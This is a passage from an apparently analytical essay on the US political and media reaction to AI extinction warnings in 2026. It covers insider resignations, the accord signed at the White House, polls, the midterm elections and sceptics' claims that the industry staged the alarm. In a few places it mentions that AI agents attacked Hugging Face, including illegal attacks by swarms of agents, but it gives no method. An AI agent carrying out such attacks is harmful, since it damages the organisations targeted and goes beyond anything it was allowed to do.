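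Anthropic's chief executive joined in on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up (Amodei, 2026). Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours. Two days later AI led the evening news on the big American networks, according to *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* (Bonilla, 2026).

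Lawmakers heard about it from the people around them. Two parents asked Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who had introduced bills on AI oversight, what was going on while he was watching his daughter play hockey that week. Hindustan Times' *America’s great AI freakout has begun* reports that other lawmakers asked him similar questions. Lincoln Square's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* quotes Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, who called Coxon's words "scary as hell." Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots," and he thought a pause was impossible because China wouldn't join it.

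The warnings did not persuade Trump. Asked on 11 September whether he had concerns about extinction, he said he had none, except about losing to other countries. Axios reported that by 14 September he had rejected guardrails for AI, saying the country needed only a "STRONG AND SMART" president. He later called the fears a hoax. Oliphant (2026), in *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead*, thought the average member of Congress had probably known little about how fast the models were developing.

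On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council. Six days later they signed an accord at the White House with Trump, Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia. Trump called it "self-policing". AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and mainly about measures such as internal and external safety audits, though it left room for later regulation.

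The warnings of 2026 were much louder than those of 2023, and they followed a real attack. Yet the White House's response was weaker than in 2023, when Biden's order legally required companies to report their safety tests. Who was president seems to have mattered more than how alarming the news was.

### Did the attention last?

Some observers thought the episode would be over within days. *What the Hell Happened This Week?* (Josh of Arc, 2026) quotes the writer Claire Berlinski, who predicted "a minor social media brouhaha" with no effect in Congress. By early December, she had been wrong about the public reaction but right so far about legislation. AP reported on 4 December that several bills and drafts on AI regulation were circulating in Congress, some with support from both parties. The proposals included federal safety standards, mandatory incident reporting by companies and a required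 "kill switch". Lawmakers hadn't agreed on which ideas to put in a final bill, or on whether federal rules should override state rules.

Advocates also kept pressing Congress to act. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argued for a new committee of both houses. On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency and again demanded a ban on superintelligence.

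But part of this attention was new. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reports that on 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for "evolving limits" on how much smarter than people superintelligence becomes. The same day, Amodei set out principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Congress was also holding hearings that week on Nvidia and the danger of its chips reaching China. A lawmaker who talked about AI in early December may have been reacting to that week's news rather than September's.

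Twelve weeks is also too short a period to judge by. In 2023, five months passed between the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, and the retreat came more than a year after that.

SmarterArticles takes the gloomier view that "nothing happened" even in September. It points out that polls had found majorities expecting disaster, yet only about 300 people joined what the campaign group PauseAI called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. But that protest took place in London in February, seven months before the September warnings, so it can't show how people reacted to them. SmarterArticles also claims that the September week "did move the numbers", but it compares the 63% in Politico's poll with 53% in an October 2025 poll that asked a different question.

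*AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports a poll taken after the November elections by Cygnal, a Republican firm. AI came last among the reasons for people's votes, at 1%, but when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth biggest cause of the backlash against Republicans, but he campaigns on AI risk and gives no data for this. His count of the votes in Congress is better supported. Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so a strict law that Trump opposed would need at least 11 Republican senators and perhaps 40 House Republicans.

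In its coverage of the warnings, Hindustan Times described the view that AI *will* lead to extinction as "a fringe opinion among industry experts" in the same week that company heads were talking about the risk. These are compatible, because people can take the risk seriously without believing extinction is certain. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, for example, is well short of certainty.

### Incidents, insiders, capabilities or the press?

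Wiblin believes the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation did the most to build support in Congress for action. Faster progress in AI and how the press covered the story are the other obvious explanations. Checking the order of events can rule out a few explanations.

| Possible cause | Before Sanders and Casar announced their ban (3 September)? | Before the White House accord (29 September)? | Hard to separate from |
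|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks by AI agents | Yes | Yes | The capabilities that made them possible |
| Warnings from insiders | Only the July letter and older warnings | Yes | Coverage of the warnings |
| Greater capabilities | Yes | Yes | Both of the above |
| Heavy media coverage | Some | Yes | Warnings from insiders |

The ban was announced five days before Coxon's resignation, so the resignation can't have prompted the announcement. The Hugging Face attack could have, and Sanders's office cited such incidents. But Sanders had already raised extinction in a bill in March, so he might have decided on the ban without the attack.

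All four causes were already in place before the accord, so the order of events can't show which of them led to it. Comparing September with quieter moments helps a little. In March 2026 the Oscar-winning director Daniel Roher released a documentary on AI's risks, which he told reporters had made less of an impression than he expected. Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică*, which relays an essay from the *New York Times*, mentions a warning by the entrepreneur Matt Shumer that went viral about six months before Coxon's. Neither set off anything comparable, so warnings alone apparently weren't enough, at least when they came from people outside the big laboratories.

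The attack alone wasn't enough either. Most people in Engagious's August focus groups hadn't heard of it, though it alarmed many of them once they had. Coxon's warning probably made people aware of the attack, which in turn made the warning believable. Soares, who has been giving the same warning for years, said it "never broke containment until now".

This explanation doesn't easily account for the letter of 28 July, which employees wrote after the attack but which had no such effect. One difference is that METR and others hadn't yet published their reports on what the agents did. Another is that Coxon quit his job, which makes a better story than signing a letter.

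Greater capabilities are the hardest cause to isolate because they contributed to the others. Weaker agents couldn't have broken into Hugging Face, and Amodei cited faster progress since the summer as a reason for writing his essay. Josh of Arc points out that on the morning of Coxon's post, people on X were already excited about reports that an OpenAI model had solved a version of a famous math problem. Someone who started worrying about AI that Tuesday could have been reacting to the post or to those reports.

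The role of the press is hard to assess for a different reason. In Gottheimer's account, coverage alarmed constituents, who then questioned their representative, which is how Walgrave and Van Aelst expected media influence to work. But the press was covering a real event, which may have alarmed people however it was framed. To isolate the effect of framing, a researcher would need some outlets to have presented Coxon's resignation as a story about human survival and others as a workplace dispute, with lawmakers who followed only one or the other.

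Governments didn't need an incident to respond in 2023. They produced an executive order and a summit after new capabilities, warnings from insiders and heavy media coverage, although there had been no attack.

### Were the companies driving the coverage?

Sceptics across the political spectrum thought that the industry had engineered the September alarm. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, the technology writer Bode (2026) noted that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, and called the press's obsession with doomsday a misdirection, drawing attention away from America's regulators, who no longer function. Ten days later, in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) blamed technology companies for persuading journalists to panic. Bonilla, writing for a conservative media-monitoring site, accused the networks of helping the industry towards "regulatory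 capture", in which companies get rules that suit them.

Others saw the warnings as a sales pitch. Dagens PS's *Domedagen är AI-branschens bästa säljargument*, a column on a Swedish business site, observed that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and that Coxon's post had reached 140 million views from an account that had hardly posted before. In *L'Humanité détruite par l'IA ?*, the French entrepreneur Epelboin (2026) suggested there was an orchestrated campaign to protect American companies' closed models from free Chinese ones.

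The companies had motives. Anthropic's shares went on sale in November, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that they rose about 8% on the news of Amodei's second essay, in which he announced that the company would delay work on its next model by at least six weeks. The rise is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because it reflects one day's trading in a share that had fallen below its offer price the week before. OpenAI instead postponed its share sale until 2027, with Altman citing safety concerns, according to The Irish Times' *‘A lot of ’em can’t even spell AI’* (2026).

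Motives don't show who started the coverage, and the dates fit the sceptics' account poorly. The attack on Hugging Face embarrassed OpenAI, and outsiders investigated it. Coxon criticised both companies, and Amodei published his essay four days later, when the story had already spread widely. None of the sceptics offers direct evidence that anyone at Anthropic arranged the post. Kommersant's *«Огромные команды с гигантскими бюджетами работают над уничтожением человечества»*, a Russian review of the world's press, quotes a writer in *Der Spiegel* who would have dismissed the warnings as "PR through fear" six months earlier. Illegal attacks by swarms of agents, and independent reports on them, had changed his mind. Newport, who thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale, talked to people connected to the companies and came to think that sincere belief drives much of the companies' recklessness.

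A more modest version of the sceptical reading is more convincing. Company leaders probably prolonged the coverage and shaped the official response, though they didn't start the coverage. Amodei had proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, and he later noted that the accord recommended similar steps. The government's main response to fears about the industry therefore came partly from the industry. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei called for further measures, including independent testing with government power to block unsafe models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Casar thought even this fell short of the ban he wanted.

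### Copyright, jobs and energy in 2026

Energy and the environment show no sign of losing attention. In the Associated Press poll published on 16 September, about two-thirds of Democrats were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025, according to Common Dreams. This is the closest thing to a before-and-after measure, but the earlier figure is a year too old to isolate the effect of September's warnings. Concern could have risen steeply by August and then slipped.

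The election results also suggest that two months of talk about extinction didn't make voters forget about data centres being built near them. Mills counts 40 wins for opponents of data centres in 41 local contests, one more than *Reason* counted. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had included hard-line stances on data centres in their platforms.

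The warnings may even have helped opponents of data centres. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 28% gave environmental reasons for their views on local data centres and 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry. If fear of superintelligence was adding to the opposition, the 13% figure should have risen after September, but nobody seems to have asked the question again.

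The evidence on jobs is only anecdotal, but it suggests that the alarm brought them more attention. At a conference on 15 September, a week after Coxon's post, Sanders spoke about tens of millions of lost jobs, lonely teenagers, mass surveillance and threats to elections before turning to what AI's own leaders were saying. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told *Newsweek*'s post-election webinar that young union members in Michigan were worried about the careers they were just starting. He had heard less about any one thing AI was doing than about a feeling that the world was slipping out of their control. Voters like these may not separate near-term worries from long-term ones.

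Copyright is the issue most likely to have lost attention, but no published figures cover it. AP's December list of leading proposals leaves out copyright, jobs and electricity bills, as would be expected in an article about AI's worst harms. The White House's March framework for AI legislation included intellectual property, electricity costs and protecting children. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested that Democrats might get further by fitting their proposals to that framework. If they take his advice, Congress could send Trump a bill that combines rules on dangerous AI systems with provisions for songwriters and electricity customers.
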